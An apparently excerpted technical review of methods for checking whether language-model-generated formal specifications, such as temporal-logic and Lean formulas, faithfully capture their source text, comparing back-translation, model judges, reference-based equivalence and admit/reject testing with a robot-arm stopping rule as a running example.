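The repair loop stops as soon as the two formulas agree, which gives every rule up to four chances to pass. Repeating a test until it succeeds normally makes success less informative. A repair also need not change the formula that the user wants to check. For Claude, 55% of the diagnoses on traffic rules and 60% on wildlife rules attributed the disagreement to the re-formalization. In those cases the loop changed only the second formula, which Z3 compares with the first. That is reasonable if the re-formalization was at fault, but the human judge agreed with the system about which translation was faulty in only 7 of 11 cases.

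The published counts allow a rough test of whether agreement after repair is worth less. Take the four runs in which each model diagnosed its own translations:

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas agree | 258 rules, 39 drifted | 378 rules, 57 drifted |
| Formulas not shown to agree | 195 rules, 47 drifted | 75 rules, 23 drifted |

The loop stops repairing a rule once its formulas agree, so repair could only add rules to the first row. It added 120, of which 18 (15.0%) had drift, compared with 15.1% of the rules that agreed at the first attempt. By this measure, repair did not make agreement weaker evidence.

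The repair loop doesn't seem to have restored much meaning either. Among the 195 rules that began in disagreement, the number with drift fell only from 47 to 41. Most of the rise in agreement, from 44.7% to 85.3%, therefore probably came from removing false alarms rather than from correcting formulas. Anyone who runs such a loop could record which translation each repair changed, since repairs that never changed the first formula cannot have improved it.

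### Errors that survive the round trip

A more basic weakness is that the solver's comparison doesn't use the original sentence after the first translation. Suppose a model formalizes the robot-arm requirement as formula 1, `G(near → F[0,0.5] stopped)`, which omits the condition about the reset. An accurate back-translation is "Whenever a person is within 2 m, the arm is stopped at some moment in the next half second." Formalizing that sentence accurately produces formula 1 again, so Z3 finds no difference. More accurate second and third translations therefore make it more certain that a mistake in the first will go undetected.

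Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this with a similar example, in which both formulas omit the same condition. They advise against using formulas in safety-critical systems, even ones that passed, unless a qualified expert has independently reviewed them. Agreement is probably still some evidence of a correct translation, because a rule that is hard to translate once is hard to translate again, so the rules that come through unchanged tend to be the easier ones. Liu and colleagues also warn that round trips are not always a reliable guide to the first translation. Dai and colleagues report better results from formalizing the text separately in two languages.

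Comparing the back-translation with the original sentence reveals the error in formula 1, because the back-translation never mentions a reset. If the solver finds that the two formulas agree, the back-translation probably describes the first formula accurately, since a model could recover the formula from it. A person can then test the first translation, which the solver did not test, by comparing the back-translation with the original sentence.

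Exceptions can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Some legal rules suspend a duty under certain conditions, and the back-translation can turn the exception into a positive statement. In an invented example, a rule says that a driver need not signal in a private car park. The first formula could be correct, but if the back-translation reads "drivers do not signal in private car parks", the second formula may forbid signalling there. Z3 then reports a difference, which wastes time but doesn't let a wrong formula through. Someone who read only the back-translation would misunderstand what the correct formula means.

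Such exceptions were one of four patterns that Amrollahi and colleagues found in the 26 rules that all three kinds of repair failed to fix. The other three were a vocabulary that lacked a needed term, nested conditions whose "and" and "or" were arranged differently after translation, and numerical limits that no longer depended on another quantity.

### One English sentence for three formulas

Formulas 2, 3 and 4 for the robot arm cause a different problem:

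- Formula 2: `G(near → F[0,0.5](stopped U reset))`
- Formula 3: `G(near → F[0,0.5](stopped W reset))`
- Formula 4: `G(near → F[0,0.5](stopped AND (stopped W reset)))`

A fluent translator could render all three as "Whenever a person is within 2 m, the arm stops within half a second and stays stopped until the operator resets it." That is almost word for word the original requirement, so a careful reader would approve any of them. But the three differ in two situations.

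| Formula | May the arm stay stopped forever if nobody resets it? | If the reset button is jammed down, must the arm stop for a person? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, but only for a moment at a time |

The second column follows from the difference between U and W. The third follows from what both operators mean when their second part is already true. If `reset` holds now, then `stopped U reset` and `stopped W reset` are both true, whether or not the arm is moving. If a jammed button kept `reset` true, formulas 2 and 3 would let the arm keep moving beside a person. Formula 4 also requires the arm to be stopped at some moment in the next half second, but after that moment it lets the arm move until the next half second requires another stop.

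A round trip doesn't reliably reveal any of this. A model will formalize the shared English sentence as whichever of the three formulas it tends to generate. If it generated the same formula the first time, Z3 reports agreement. If not, Z3 reports a difference, but the English sentence doesn't show the reader what the difference is.

Hiding the requirement from the translator helps less here than it did with the array. The symbols `near`, `stopped` and `reset` are enough to suggest an ordinary safety rule, and a model that has seen many such rules may write down the usual one. Replacing the names with neutral letters before translation and restoring them afterwards would weaken that suggestion. The instructions can matter too. claimcheck prompts its first model to leave out structure that carries no meaning, such as a double negation. In formula 4, the first `stopped` looks like a repetition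 of the second, so a model following this instruction could drop the only part that distinguishes formula 4 from formula 3.

A more literal rendering of formula 4 would be:

> At every moment when a person is within 2 m, there must be a moment in the next half second at which the arm is not moving. From that moment, the arm must stay still until the operator resets it, or forever if nobody ever does. If the operator is already resetting it at that moment, it may move again immediately.

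A literal rendering is clumsy, but it gives the reader something to object to. For "until", it has to say whether the final event must ever happen and what the formula requires if that event is already happening. For a time limit, it has to say when the clock starts. In these formulas, every moment with a person nearby starts a separate half-second limit, so a person who stays beside the arm after a reset triggers the rule again. For a conditional rule, it should add that the formula requires nothing of the arm if the condition never holds.

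A rule-based translator suits this job because it can explain each of the operators U, W and F the same way wherever it occurs. A language model could then make the text read more smoothly, but it might blur the differences between the operators again. In a long specification, readers are unlikely to study four sentences per formula carefully, so it may work better to turn the explanations into questions. The people who wrote the stopping rule may never have thought about a jammed reset button, but they can say whether the arm should stop when the button jams.

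## Asking a model to compare the formula with the text

A model judge is a language model that reads the original text and the formula and assesses whether they mean the same thing. The formula isn't translated back into English, so a fluent sentence can't hide the difference between U and W. But the judge has to understand the formal language, and a person who can't read the formula can't easily follow the comparison.

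### Judges that give a verdict or a score

The simplest judge is a general-purpose model prompted with the text, the formula and often a few solved examples. The model outputs "faithful" or "unfaithful". Its output can vary between runs, so some researchers run it several times and accept the formula only if enough of the outputs are "faithful". Requiring nine out of nine rather than five lets through fewer wrong formulas, but also fewer correct ones.

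A trained scorer outputs a number instead. In an early example, Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *FormalAlign*, trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on mathematical statements paired with their Lean versions. The model learned to predict the Lean code from the English, and to represent matching texts by similar internal vectors. For a new pair, it produces two numbers:

- Certainty is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the formula's tokens (symbols or word fragments), given the English text.
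- Similarity is the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for the text and for the formula.

The final score is the average of certainty and similarity, and FormalAlign accepts a formula that scores above 0.7. Because certainty is averaged over tokens, one wrong token may lower the score only slightly. If a formula has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.95, certainty is 0.95. Replacing one token with a wrong number that has a probability of 0.01 lowers certainty only to about 0.91. With similarity unchanged, the score falls by 0.02, and a correct formula in an unusual style could easily lose more.

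In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) avoid this average by using a generative reward model, which scores a formula using a language model's ordinary next-word predictions. They ask a model with 27 billion parameters whether the formula correctly formalizes the text, and compute P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) from its probabilities for the two answers. For training, they used the solver Z3 to determine which candidates were equivalent to each problem's reference formula. They also trained on reference formulas with small deliberate errors, such as a reversed comparison. Once trained, the scorer needs only the text and the candidate formula.

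### Comparing phrase by phrase

In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) give a judge the text and the formula, along with the source passages that explain the text's terms, the definitions the formula uses, and any assumptions the source leaves unstated. The judge links each phrase to the part of the formula that expresses it, and labels the link faithful, unfaithful or undecidable. Either side of a link can be empty. For example, the formula may omit a phrase, which is a defect if the phrase states a condition but harmless if it is a passing comment.

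The labels determine the verdict, without a threshold. A formula is unfaithful if any link is unfaithful, undecidable if no link is unfaithful but at least one is undecidable, and faithful otherwise.

For formula 3 of the robot arm, `G(near → F[0,0.5](stopped W reset))`, a careful judge could produce these links:

| Phrase | Part of the formula | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Whenever a person is within 2 m" | `G(near → ...)` | Undecidable: the sentence doesn't specify where on the arm the 2 m starts |
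| "the arm must stop within 0.5 s" | `F[0,0.5](...)` | Unfaithful: if `reset` is already true, the arm need not stop |
| "stay stopped until the operator resets it" | `stopped W reset` | Faithful |

The sentence contains two requirements, to stop and to stay stopped, but the formula mentions `stopped` only once. A judge can easily overlook this if it gives a single verdict, and is more likely to notice it if it has to match each requirement to part of the formula. Formula 4 has a separate `stopped` for each requirement, but the best verdict it could get would still be "undecidable" until the factory decides how to measure the 2 m.

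### Testing a judge on labelled pairs

Researchers test a judge on pairs of text and formula that people have already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. They need to count its false acceptances (wrong formulas that it accepts) and false rejections (correct formulas that it rejects) separately, because overall accuracy can hide either. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) presents ProofNetVerif, a dataset of 3,752 labelled pairs. Each entry has an English statement, a reference formalization in Lean, a model's formalization and the human label. Only 1,142 of the pairs are faithful, so a judge that rejected every formula would be right 70% of the time.

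Most papers report precision, the share of accepted formulas that are faithful, and recall, the share of faithful formulas that the judge accepts. Precision depends heavily on the share of test formulas that are wrong. Lu and colleagues made 21 wrong formulas for every correct one by, for instance, changing a constant or an exponent, swapping = and ≠, or taking the formula from another problem. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong formulas accepted, as implied by the reported figures.

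| Test set | Judge | Precision | Recall | Wrong formulas accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library statements | GPT-4 | 26.3% | 88.7% | 11.8% |
| Library statements | FormalAlign | 93.7% | 86.4% | 0.3% |
| Competition problems | GPT-4 | 51.1% | 94.7% | 4.3% |
| Competition problems | FormalAlign | 66.7% | 63.4% | 1.5% |

GPT-4 rejected 88% of the wrong formulas, even though its precision was only 26.3%. FormalAlign accepted fewer wrong formulas than GPT-4, but it also rejected more than a third of the correct ones on competition problems, which differ from its training data.

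As in claimcheck's benchmark, the made-up errors may be easier to detect than real ones. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) argue that FormalAlign's method misses the kinds of mistakes that more advanced translators make. They found no released implementation of the method, and their own version fell short of the published results.

### Comparing with a reference formula

Poiroux and colleagues also developed BEq+, which uses no language model. It runs a fixed set of Lean proof tactics to try to prove the candidate from the reference formula, and then the reference from the candidate. It accepts the candidate if both proofs succeed. The main search for each proof may use only the formula it starts from.

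On ProofNetVerif, BEq+ had a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 48.3%, which corresponds to about 11 false acceptances among 2,610 wrong formulas and about 590 false rejections among 1,142 correct ones. The false rejections occur when its tactics fail to prove that two equivalent formulas are equivalent. They matter little for ranking translators, since BEq+ scores had a correlation of 0.974 with the accuracy that people measured over 65 combinations of model and method. But for someone checking a single formula, a rejection is only weak evidence that the formula is wrong.

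More fundamentally, BEq+ needs a correct formula to compare with. An engineer formalizing a new requirement doesn't have one, and if they did, they could use it instead of the candidate. Reference-based metrics are therefore useful for evaluating translators and judges, or for labelling training data, as Singh and colleagues did with Z3. Even these uses depend on the references being correct, and Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in nearly a third of the references in ProofNet, the collection of undergraduate problems on which their dataset is based.

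The human labels are also open to dispute. *SemantEq* (2026) changed 102 labels in ProofNetVerif's test set, all from equivalent to non-equivalent. Some of the changes may reflect a different question, because SemantEq tests equivalence with the reference formula, while the original labels concern the English text. People made the final decisions, but 88 of the 102 pairs were reviewed because SemantEq's own tools had failed to establish equivalence, and a review that starts from such failures mostly finds label errors where the tool was right. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) also re-audited the pairs labelled equivalent, but its evaluator's outputs did not determine the new labels. Neither project reviewed the pairs labelled non-equivalent, so if a correct formula has that label by mistake, a judge's decision to accept it is still counted as a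 false acceptance.

### How judges performed in 2026

Patel and colleagues built MathAtlas from 103 graduate mathematics textbooks. To test judges on this material, they had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, formalize definitions and statements from it. People then labelled 200 of the formalizations that compiled, which make up the MA-Align set. The table compares judges' accuracy on MA-Align and on CriticLeanBench, an older and easier benchmark. CriticLean is a judge trained for this task.

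| Judge | CriticLeanBench | MA-Align, definitions | MA-Align, statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticLean, 14 billion parameters | 84.4% | 68% | 56% |
| CriticLean, 32 billion parameters | 86.4% | 80% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b with an earlier prompt | 85.4% | 76% | 61% |
| gpt-5.2 with a new prompt | 79.0% | 86% | 80% |

Patel and colleagues chose the 200 items to balance the two labels better, so 56% is probably little better than guessing. The judge with the lowest score on the older benchmark did best on MA-Align, although the MathAtlas examples in its prompt gave it an advantage.

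Because gpt-5.2 was expensive, the larger CriticLean model was used to score translators on MathAtlas. The best translator got 9.8% of statements right by this measure. However, CriticLean was wrong about one in four MA-Align statements, and its accuracy alone doesn't show whether 9.8% is too high or too low.

Singh and colleagues tested their scorer on 950 formulas, of which 260 were wrong but led the solver to the same answer as the reference. The scorer reached an AUROC of 0.961. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct formula scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On a smaller set, the scorer reached 0.950, compared with 0.752 for a FormalAlign-style scorer and 0.578 for round-trip back-translation. On six collections of problems in other logical styles, their scorer's AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.964.

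A high AUROC means the ranking is good, but accepting or rejecting a formula still requires a threshold. Singh and colleagues warn that a new logical style can shift the scores, so a threshold that worked before may accept too many or too few formulas. Users should therefore set the threshold using labelled formulas of the kind they intend to check.

Matching a reference formula is also different from matching intent. On a set of disputed formulas, the scorer predicted equivalence with the reference much better than a prompted judge did, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.654. But the prompted judge was better at predicting agreement with a language model panel's reading of the text, with 0.778 against 0.679. The panel included no people, so the prompted judge may have done well partly because language models share opinions.

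Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, compared a nine-vote judge with human experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each voted three times, and the majority decided. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| Formulas | Faithful ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate and research problems, translated by AI agents | 4 of 43 | 13 of 199 |
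| Undergraduate problems, translated by Llama 3.1 8B | 64 of 72 | 10 of 18 |

The same judge rejected nearly everything in the first set and accepted more than half of the wrong formulas in the second. In the first set it agreed with the experts on 78.5% of the formulas, but rejecting every formula would have given 82% agreement. One possible reason for the strictness is that the undergraduate problems need no auxiliary definitions, while the harder ones need several, which a judge has to get right before it can assess the theorem.

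Feng and colleagues tested eight models on FaithAlign, a benchmark of 460 items in which experts had linked and labelled the phrases. GPT-6 Astra was the best at finding defects, and its verdicts were 93.1% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful items. But it found every defect in 34.3% of the faulty formulas, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. It found exactly one defect in 68% of the formulas with exactly two, compared with the 48% expected if finding one had no effect on finding the other.

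One defect is enough to reject a formula, so these omissions hardly affect the verdict. They matter for repair, because correcting only the reported defects may leave the formula wrong. Even three attempts at the same check left nearly two thirds of the defects undetected on average.

### Errors that judges miss

A judge can miss an error in a formula when the text relies on a convention it doesn't state. Feng and colleagues give the example of a theorem about a vector space V in a linear algebra textbook. The book explains earlier that the scalars can be real or complex numbers, but ProofNet's formalization covers only the complex case. A judge who saw only the theorem couldn't identify this as an error.

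To test whether models notice such gaps, Feng and colleagues removed the context and unstated assumptions from 146 items, which made "undecidable" the correct answer for 85 of them. GPT-6 Astra gave that answer for only 28.2% of the 85, calling 46.3% unfaithful and 25.5% faithful. When the researchers added context that settled the meaning, first one way and then the other, Astra judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases. It could assess either reading, but without the context it usually adopted one and didn't indicate that another was possible.

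As a precaution, a user could ask for two verdicts on the robot arm, one assuming the operator counts as a person and one assuming the operator doesn't. If the verdicts differ, the factory has to decide which assumption is right. But the user has to notice the ambiguity first, and the judge may not use the relevant documents even when it has them. Even with the full context, Astra failed to link 68.6% of the defects that involved that context.

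Library definitions cause trouble when their names suggest more than they mean. In Lean's mathematical library, `deriv f x` stands for the derivative of f at x, but its value is 0 if f has no derivative there. A model might translate "f has derivative 0 at x" as `deriv f x = 0`, which is also true of the absolute value function at 0, where it has no derivative. Similarly, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. A judge that relies on the name or symbol will approve such formulas. Machine specifications can have the same problem. If a separate file defines `stopped` as "the motor has no power", a formula that uses `stopped` treats an arm that is still coasting as stopped. The judge needs to see these definitions and any others they depend on.

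### When another model family helps

A judge from the same family as the translator may make the same mistakes. For instance, if the translator tends to render "until" as U even where the final event may never happen, a closely related judge may miss the error. A judge from another family can help catch errors peculiar to one family. It can't help if the input lacks the necessary information, and it helps little if models from every family have learned the same convention from the same textbooks.

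There is little direct evidence of how large the benefit is. In MA-Align, gpt-oss-120b judged its own translations. With the earlier prompt, it judged 61% of the statements correctly, compared with 67% for Qwen3-32B, a model from another family. On CriticLeanBench, gpt-oss-120b had beaten Qwen3-32B by 14 points. This reversal would fit a tendency to overlook its own mistakes. But a six-point gap is small for so few statements, and the smaller CriticLean, which had not written the translations, lost even more accuracy from CriticLeanBench to MA-Align.

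Mixing model families doesn't guarantee a good judge either. Han and colleagues used three families, and the majority vote still rejected 39 of the 43 faithful formulas in the harder set. They pooled the votes, so the result doesn't show whether any model was more lenient towards its own family's translations.

Users can measure this for their own translator by taking a sample of its formulas that people have found to be wrong and counting how many each judge accepts. They should also run the judges on correct formulas, because otherwise a judge that rejects everything would appear to be the best.

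## Testing a specification with examples and counterexamples

Back-translation and model judges compare a whole formula with a whole text. A test checks only whether the specification treats one concrete case, such as an input with an output or a single run of the robot arm, as people would want. But a solver can often determine exactly how the specification treats that case, and people can judge the case without reading the formula.

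### Cases to admit and cases to reject

An admit test is a case that people find acceptable. If the specification excludes it, the specification is too restrictive. A reject test is a case that people find unacceptable, and if the specification allows it, the specification is too permissive.

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) gives the example of a postcondition for a sorting function that only requires the output to be as long as the input. For the input [3, 1, 2], the postcondition passes the admit test [1, 2, 3], and it would pass every other admit test because a sorted list always has the right length. It fails the reject test [3, 2, 1], because it allows this output even though the order is wrong. Conversely, a contradictory specification passes every reject test because it allows no output.

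An experiment in *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) shows the effect of using only one kind of test. The Expecto system has GPT-4.1-mini write a specification in steps, first outlining it and then defining each part. In one version, a solver checks only that the unfinished specification is neither contradictory nor trivial. In another, the solver also checks the specification against three correct input-output pairs, which are admit tests. Lee and Heo then evaluated the finished specifications on correct pairs and on wrong pairs, which they made by shuffling the outputs among the inputs. The problems came from HumanEval+, which has 164 short Python tasks, and APPS, a set of competition problems.

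| Problems | Checks while writing | Passed both kinds | Too restrictive | Too permissive | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | No tests | 93 | 42 | 24 | 5 |
| HumanEval+ | Three admit tests | 103 | 15 | 42 | 4 |
| APPS | No tests | 40 | 54 | 25 | 8 |
| APPS | Three admit tests | 59 | 11 | 51 | 6 |

The admit tests prevented most of the overly strict specifications, but the number of overly permissive ones rose from 24 to 42 and from 25 to 51. This is probably because when Expecto's attempts to define parts of a specification fail the tests, it falls back on a version that leaves those parts undefined, and an undefined part excludes nothing. The true numbers may be higher, because Lee and Heo counted a specification as strict enough if it rejected more than half of the wrong pairs.

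### Deciding a case without running anything

Many specifications can't be run like a program because they contain phrases such as "for every integer" or "there is a list such that". A solver can still decide a single case by substituting that case's values into the formula.

In one of Lee and Heo's examples, a program must find a position in a grid from which a bomb would destroy every wall. For a grid whose only cell is a wall, the correct answer is "yes, at row 1, column 1". Suppose a draft specification counts rows from 0, so it requires 0 ≤ row < 1. Substituting this answer gives 0 ≤ 1 < 1, which is false, so the draft rejects a correct answer. The solver can detect this before the model has defined "destroys every wall", because no definition of that phrase would make the formula true.

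Lahiri uses Dafny's verifier in a similar way. His tool replaces a method's code with statements that fix one input and one output, and the verifier tries to prove that this pair satisfies the contract. The tool then changes the output, and the proof should now fail. In the shared-elements problem, the proof still succeeded after the tool changed [4, 5] to [4]. This is how Lahiri found the missing condition in GPT-4's contract.

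A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the verifier may fail to find a proof that exists. For example, it may fail to prove that 97 is prime, since this can require checking every smaller number as a possible divisor. Lahiri therefore runs the reject tests only if the verifier has proved all the admit tests. The two proofs differ only in the output value, so if the admit proof succeeds and the reject proof fails, the contract is probably the reason.

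Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, test a contract by calling the method and asserting what the result should be. Dafny must prove the assertion from the contract alone, ignoring the method's code. For example, one method returns the position of a value in an array, or −1 if the value is absent. Searching [3, 2, 1, 3] for 2 should return 1, counting from 0. Dafny can prove this only if the contract excludes every other result, so one assertion replaces a separate reject test for each wrong answer. The assertions revealed that one generated contract allowed results below −1.

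The value 3 occurs at positions 0 and 3, and either is correct under the text, so the assertion has to be "0 or 3". To catch contracts that are too strict, Faria and colleagues add assertions that Dafny should not be able to prove, such as "the result is 0". Dafny could prove that assertion from another generated contract, which revealed that the contract wrongly required the first occurrence. The tester doesn't have to invent wrong outputs for this method, but does have to know every acceptable answer for the chosen input.

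Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote contracts for 110 small programs in this way, with the verifier's error messages as feedback. In a manual comparison, 106 were equivalent to contracts written by experts. The other four required more than the text did, either by specifying a result that it left open or by covering inputs that it excluded. Assertions that should fail exposed all four errors, and Claude then corrected them.

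### Making wrong cases

Most test suites already contain correct outputs, but somebody has to produce incorrect ones. The usual method is mutation, which means deliberately altering something correct.

Lahiri alters the outputs by fixed rules, up to five times per test. For example, his tool flips a Boolean, raises or lowers an integer by a random number between 1 and 10, or drops an element from a list. He could apply it to 64 of 153 Dafny specifications. In most cases, specifications labelled strong by human reviewers rejected more than 66% of the altered outputs, and those labelled weak rejected less. The shared-elements contract rejected only 60%, despite being labelled strong. Lahiri found at least two more contracts with this mismatch. One was meant to specify the largest difference between any two elements of a list, but it only required the result to be at least as large as every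 difference. For [1, 5], it would accept 100 as well as 4.

Random changes may miss the wrong outputs that matter most. *SpecRL* (2026) instead has a language model propose plausible mistakes, such as results that are off by one, and scores a specification by the share of them it rejects. It also penalizes needless preconditions. For example, if a contract for finding an array's largest element covers only arrays with more than one element, any wrong output for [3] counts as not rejected.

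An altered output can also be correct by accident. If a problem allows the list in any order, [5, 4] is as good as [4, 5], and a specification that admits both isn't too permissive. Lee and Heo set their threshold at half of the wrong pairs partly for this reason. Anyone testing a single specification can instead check whether each altered output it admits is actually wrong.

The alternative is to alter the program. The tester changes an operator or has a model write a faulty version, then runs it on different inputs until its output differs from the correct program's. That input and the wrong output form a reject test. This takes more work, but it produces errors that real code could contain.

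### Three runs of the robot arm

A test for the robot arm is a run over time, or trace. These three traces separate the four candidate formulas:

- Trace A: A person is near from 0 to 0.9 s. The arm stops at 0.3 s and restarts at 1.0 s, although nobody has reset it.
- Trace B: A person is near from 0 to 0.9 s. The arm stops at 0.3 s and stays stopped. Nobody ever resets it.
- Trace C: A person is near from 0 to 0.2 s. The operator presses reset at 0.2 s, and the arm never stops.

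| Trace | Intended | Formula 1 | Formula 2 | Formula 3 | Formula 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reject | Admits (wrong) | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| B | Admit | Admits | Rejects (wrong) | Admits | Admits |
| C | Reject | Rejects | Admits (wrong) | Admits (wrong) | Rejects |

In trace A, the arm is stopped from 0.3 s to 1.0 s, so whenever a person is nearby, the arm is stopped at some point within the next half second. This satisfies formula 1, `G(near → F[0,0.5] stopped)`. The trace violates the other three formulas because the arm does not stay stopped until a reset, as formula 2 requires, or forever, as formulas 3 and 4 require.

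In trace B, formula 2 fails because no reset ever comes, which the W in formulas 3 and 4 allows.

In trace C, the reset at 0.2 s satisfies formulas 2 and 3 even though the arm is moving, because the reset comes within half a second of every moment when the person is near. Formulas 1 and 4 require the arm to be stopped at some moment, and it never is.

Only Formula 4, `G(near → F[0,0.5](stopped AND (stopped W reset)))`, passes all three tests, but it may still be wrong. If the reset button is jammed down, all four formulas allow the arm to move beside a person between brief stops. Traces chosen to separate the candidates don't reveal an error that all of them share.

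For these traces, a solver needs no robot, only a list of the times when each symbol becomes true or false. Trace B has to be a written description because a recording ends and so can't show that a reset never comes.

### How many specifications reject every mutant

The 39.5% that Dai and colleagues cite for GPT-5's contracts comes from *Beyond Postconditions* by Richter and Wehrheim (2025). They had the chat version of GPT-5 write ten contracts for each HumanEval+ problem without seeing the code. The verification tool CrossHair then spent up to 60 seconds looking for a false alarm, meaning an input on which the correct program would violate the contract. Richter and Wehrheim tested the contracts without false alarms on faulty programs that an earlier ChatGPT model had written for the same problems, a median of 55 per problem.

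The paper describes the 39.5% in two ways. In one place it is the share of contracts *without false alarms* that rejected every faulty program, and Dai and colleagues cite it this way. In another it is the share of *all* contracts that raised no false alarm and rejected every faulty program. The counts for GPT-4o with an older prompt fit only the second description. About 220 of its 1,640 contracts raised no false alarm, and the reported share for that prompt is 4.8%. Under the first description, that would be 10 or 11 contracts, too few for the 15 problems that the paper counts as having at least one such contract. If 39.5% is a share of all contracts, then about 49% of GPT-5's contracts without false alarms rejected every faulty program, because 81.1% of its contracts raised no false alarm.

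Even so, about half of the contracts that looked safe to use accepted at least one faulty program. This test used inputs already known to trigger each fault. When CrossHair searched for such inputs instead, the 39.5% fell to 29.9%.

Richter and Wehrheim's figures also show that even a large set of admit tests can miss contracts that are too strict. HumanEval+ has 775 tests per problem on average, and 89.0% of GPT-5's contracts accepted the correct output in all of them. CrossHair searched valid inputs beyond the tests, and at most 84.0% of any model's contracts were free of violations. So a few percent of contracts passed all the tests but rejected a correct output on another input.

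Using too few mutants can also make specifications look stricter than they are. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) tests postconditions for Python and Java methods, including their completeness, which is the ability to reject mutants. GPT-5 scored 33.1% for completeness with a random tenth of the mutants, 26.2% with four fifths, and 25.5% with all of them, so adding more mutants eventually makes little difference.

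Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, report a result that seems to contradict these. Six models wrote specifications in Rocq for the same 164 problems. Each problem had about 756 admit tests on average and 10 reject tests from altered programs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview acted as the prover and also wrote the best specifications:

| Stage | Gemini's specifications | Human-written specifications |
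|---|---|---|
| First admit test proved | 100 | 124 |
| All admit tests proved | 46 | 50 |

Across all six models, 107 specifications passed every admit test, and the reject tests eliminated none of them. Yang and colleagues conclude that a specification passing all the admit tests is typically precise enough to reject wrong implementations. This can't be true in general, because a specification that allows everything passes every admit test. The models also had a correct program in their prompts, which makes it easier to write a precise specification. The reject tests also relied partly on a language model's judgement. Gemini first judged whether a specification admitted a wrong output and attempted a proof only if it judged that the specification did, so a wrong judgement could hide an error.

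Yang and colleagues also interpret the fall from 100 to 46 as evidence that a single test is not enough. But results for the human-written specifications, which experts had reviewed, fell just as steeply, so much of the fall probably reflects the difficulty of completing hundreds of proofs. Gemini passed every stage on 28% of the problems. That figure is better read as a lower limit on how many of its specifications were adequate for these tests than as an estimate of how many were correct.

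### Test cases written by a language model

In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) had GPT-5 write tests from the requirements, because writing them by hand is slow. They used Alloy, a language for describing objects and the relations between them. An Alloy test lists every object and relation in a small example, and a solver checks whether the specification allows the example.

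For the requirement "Only students can be enrolled in courses", GPT-5 wrote an admit test with an enrolled student and a reject test with an enrolled professor who is not a student. These tests expose the incorrect formula "every student is enrolled in something", but not "no professor is enrolled in a course", which was the most common mistake by Cunha and Macedo's own students. An admit test with an enrolled person who is both a professor and a student would expose that mistake.

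The study covered 43 requirements, each with a reference formula and many wrong formulas that students had submitted over the years. GPT-5 wrote three tests of each kind per requirement. With example tests in the prompt, 247 of the 258 tests (96%) were valid and agreed with the reference. Without example tests, only 46% met both conditions, and most of the failures were due to syntax errors.

Cunha and Macedo then measured how many of the students' wrong formulas got past the tests:

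| Tests of each kind | Requirements evaluated | Wrong formulas undetected, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 38.1% |
| 2 | 34 | 17.0% |
| 3 | 36 | 9.9% |
| 4 | 35 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 35 | 6.4% |

The first few tests of each kind helped most. GPT-5's tests caught every wrong formula for only five requirements, even with five tests of each kind. For most requirements, two well-chosen tests of each kind would have been enough, but choosing them would require knowing the wrong formulas in advance.

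These figures are probably better than a user would get. They include only the requirements for which every test agreed with the reference, and someone checking a new formula has no reference for discarding bad tests. The wrong formulas came from students, and language models may make subtler mistakes.

### Probing a theorem by its consequences

A theorem statement has no outputs to alter, so it is tested with other statements instead. Mohammad and Sheikh call these statements probes in their method, Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting. A forward probe should follow from the theorem. If it doesn't follow from the formalization, the formalization is too weak. A backward probe should imply the theorem. If it doesn't imply the formalization, the formalization is too strong.

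For the extreme value theorem, a forward probe could be "every continuous function on [0, 1] ∪ [2, 3] attains its maximum", which the version restricted to intervals doesn't cover. A backward probe could be the same theorem for a wider class of functions that includes all continuous ones. This more general theorem implies version A, but it can't imply version B, which is false for the empty set.

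To make probes, a program creates incorrect versions of the English statement, for example by dropping a hypothesis or swapping "for every" and "there is". A language model proposes probes that would distinguish the original from each incorrect version, and a model translates them into Lean. A prover then tests each probe against the formalization. The score is the weighted share of probes that gave the expected result. Mohammad and Sheikh accept a formalization that scores at least 0.93, reject one below 0.78, and leave the rest for people to review.

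On formalizations with deliberate errors, the method detected 89.6% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a model judge detected 63.3% and back-translation 58.9%. Mohammad and Sheikh also ran the method and the judge on 384 formalizations that a language model wrote and two experts labelled. They measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The method's agreement with the experts' labels was 0.77 and the judge's was 0.58, compared with 0.81 between the two experts.

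The 384 formalizations are better evidence than the larger test, because in that test the researchers used fixed rules to insert the same four types of error that the probes target.

The method also has the same logical problem as Mohammad and Sheikh's definition of faithfulness. If a forward probe is itself a theorem, the prover can derive it even from version C, unless it runs out of time. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to improve the method by removing false alarms, but such provers could also make it miss more errors of this kind. Requiring each proof to use the formalization would help.

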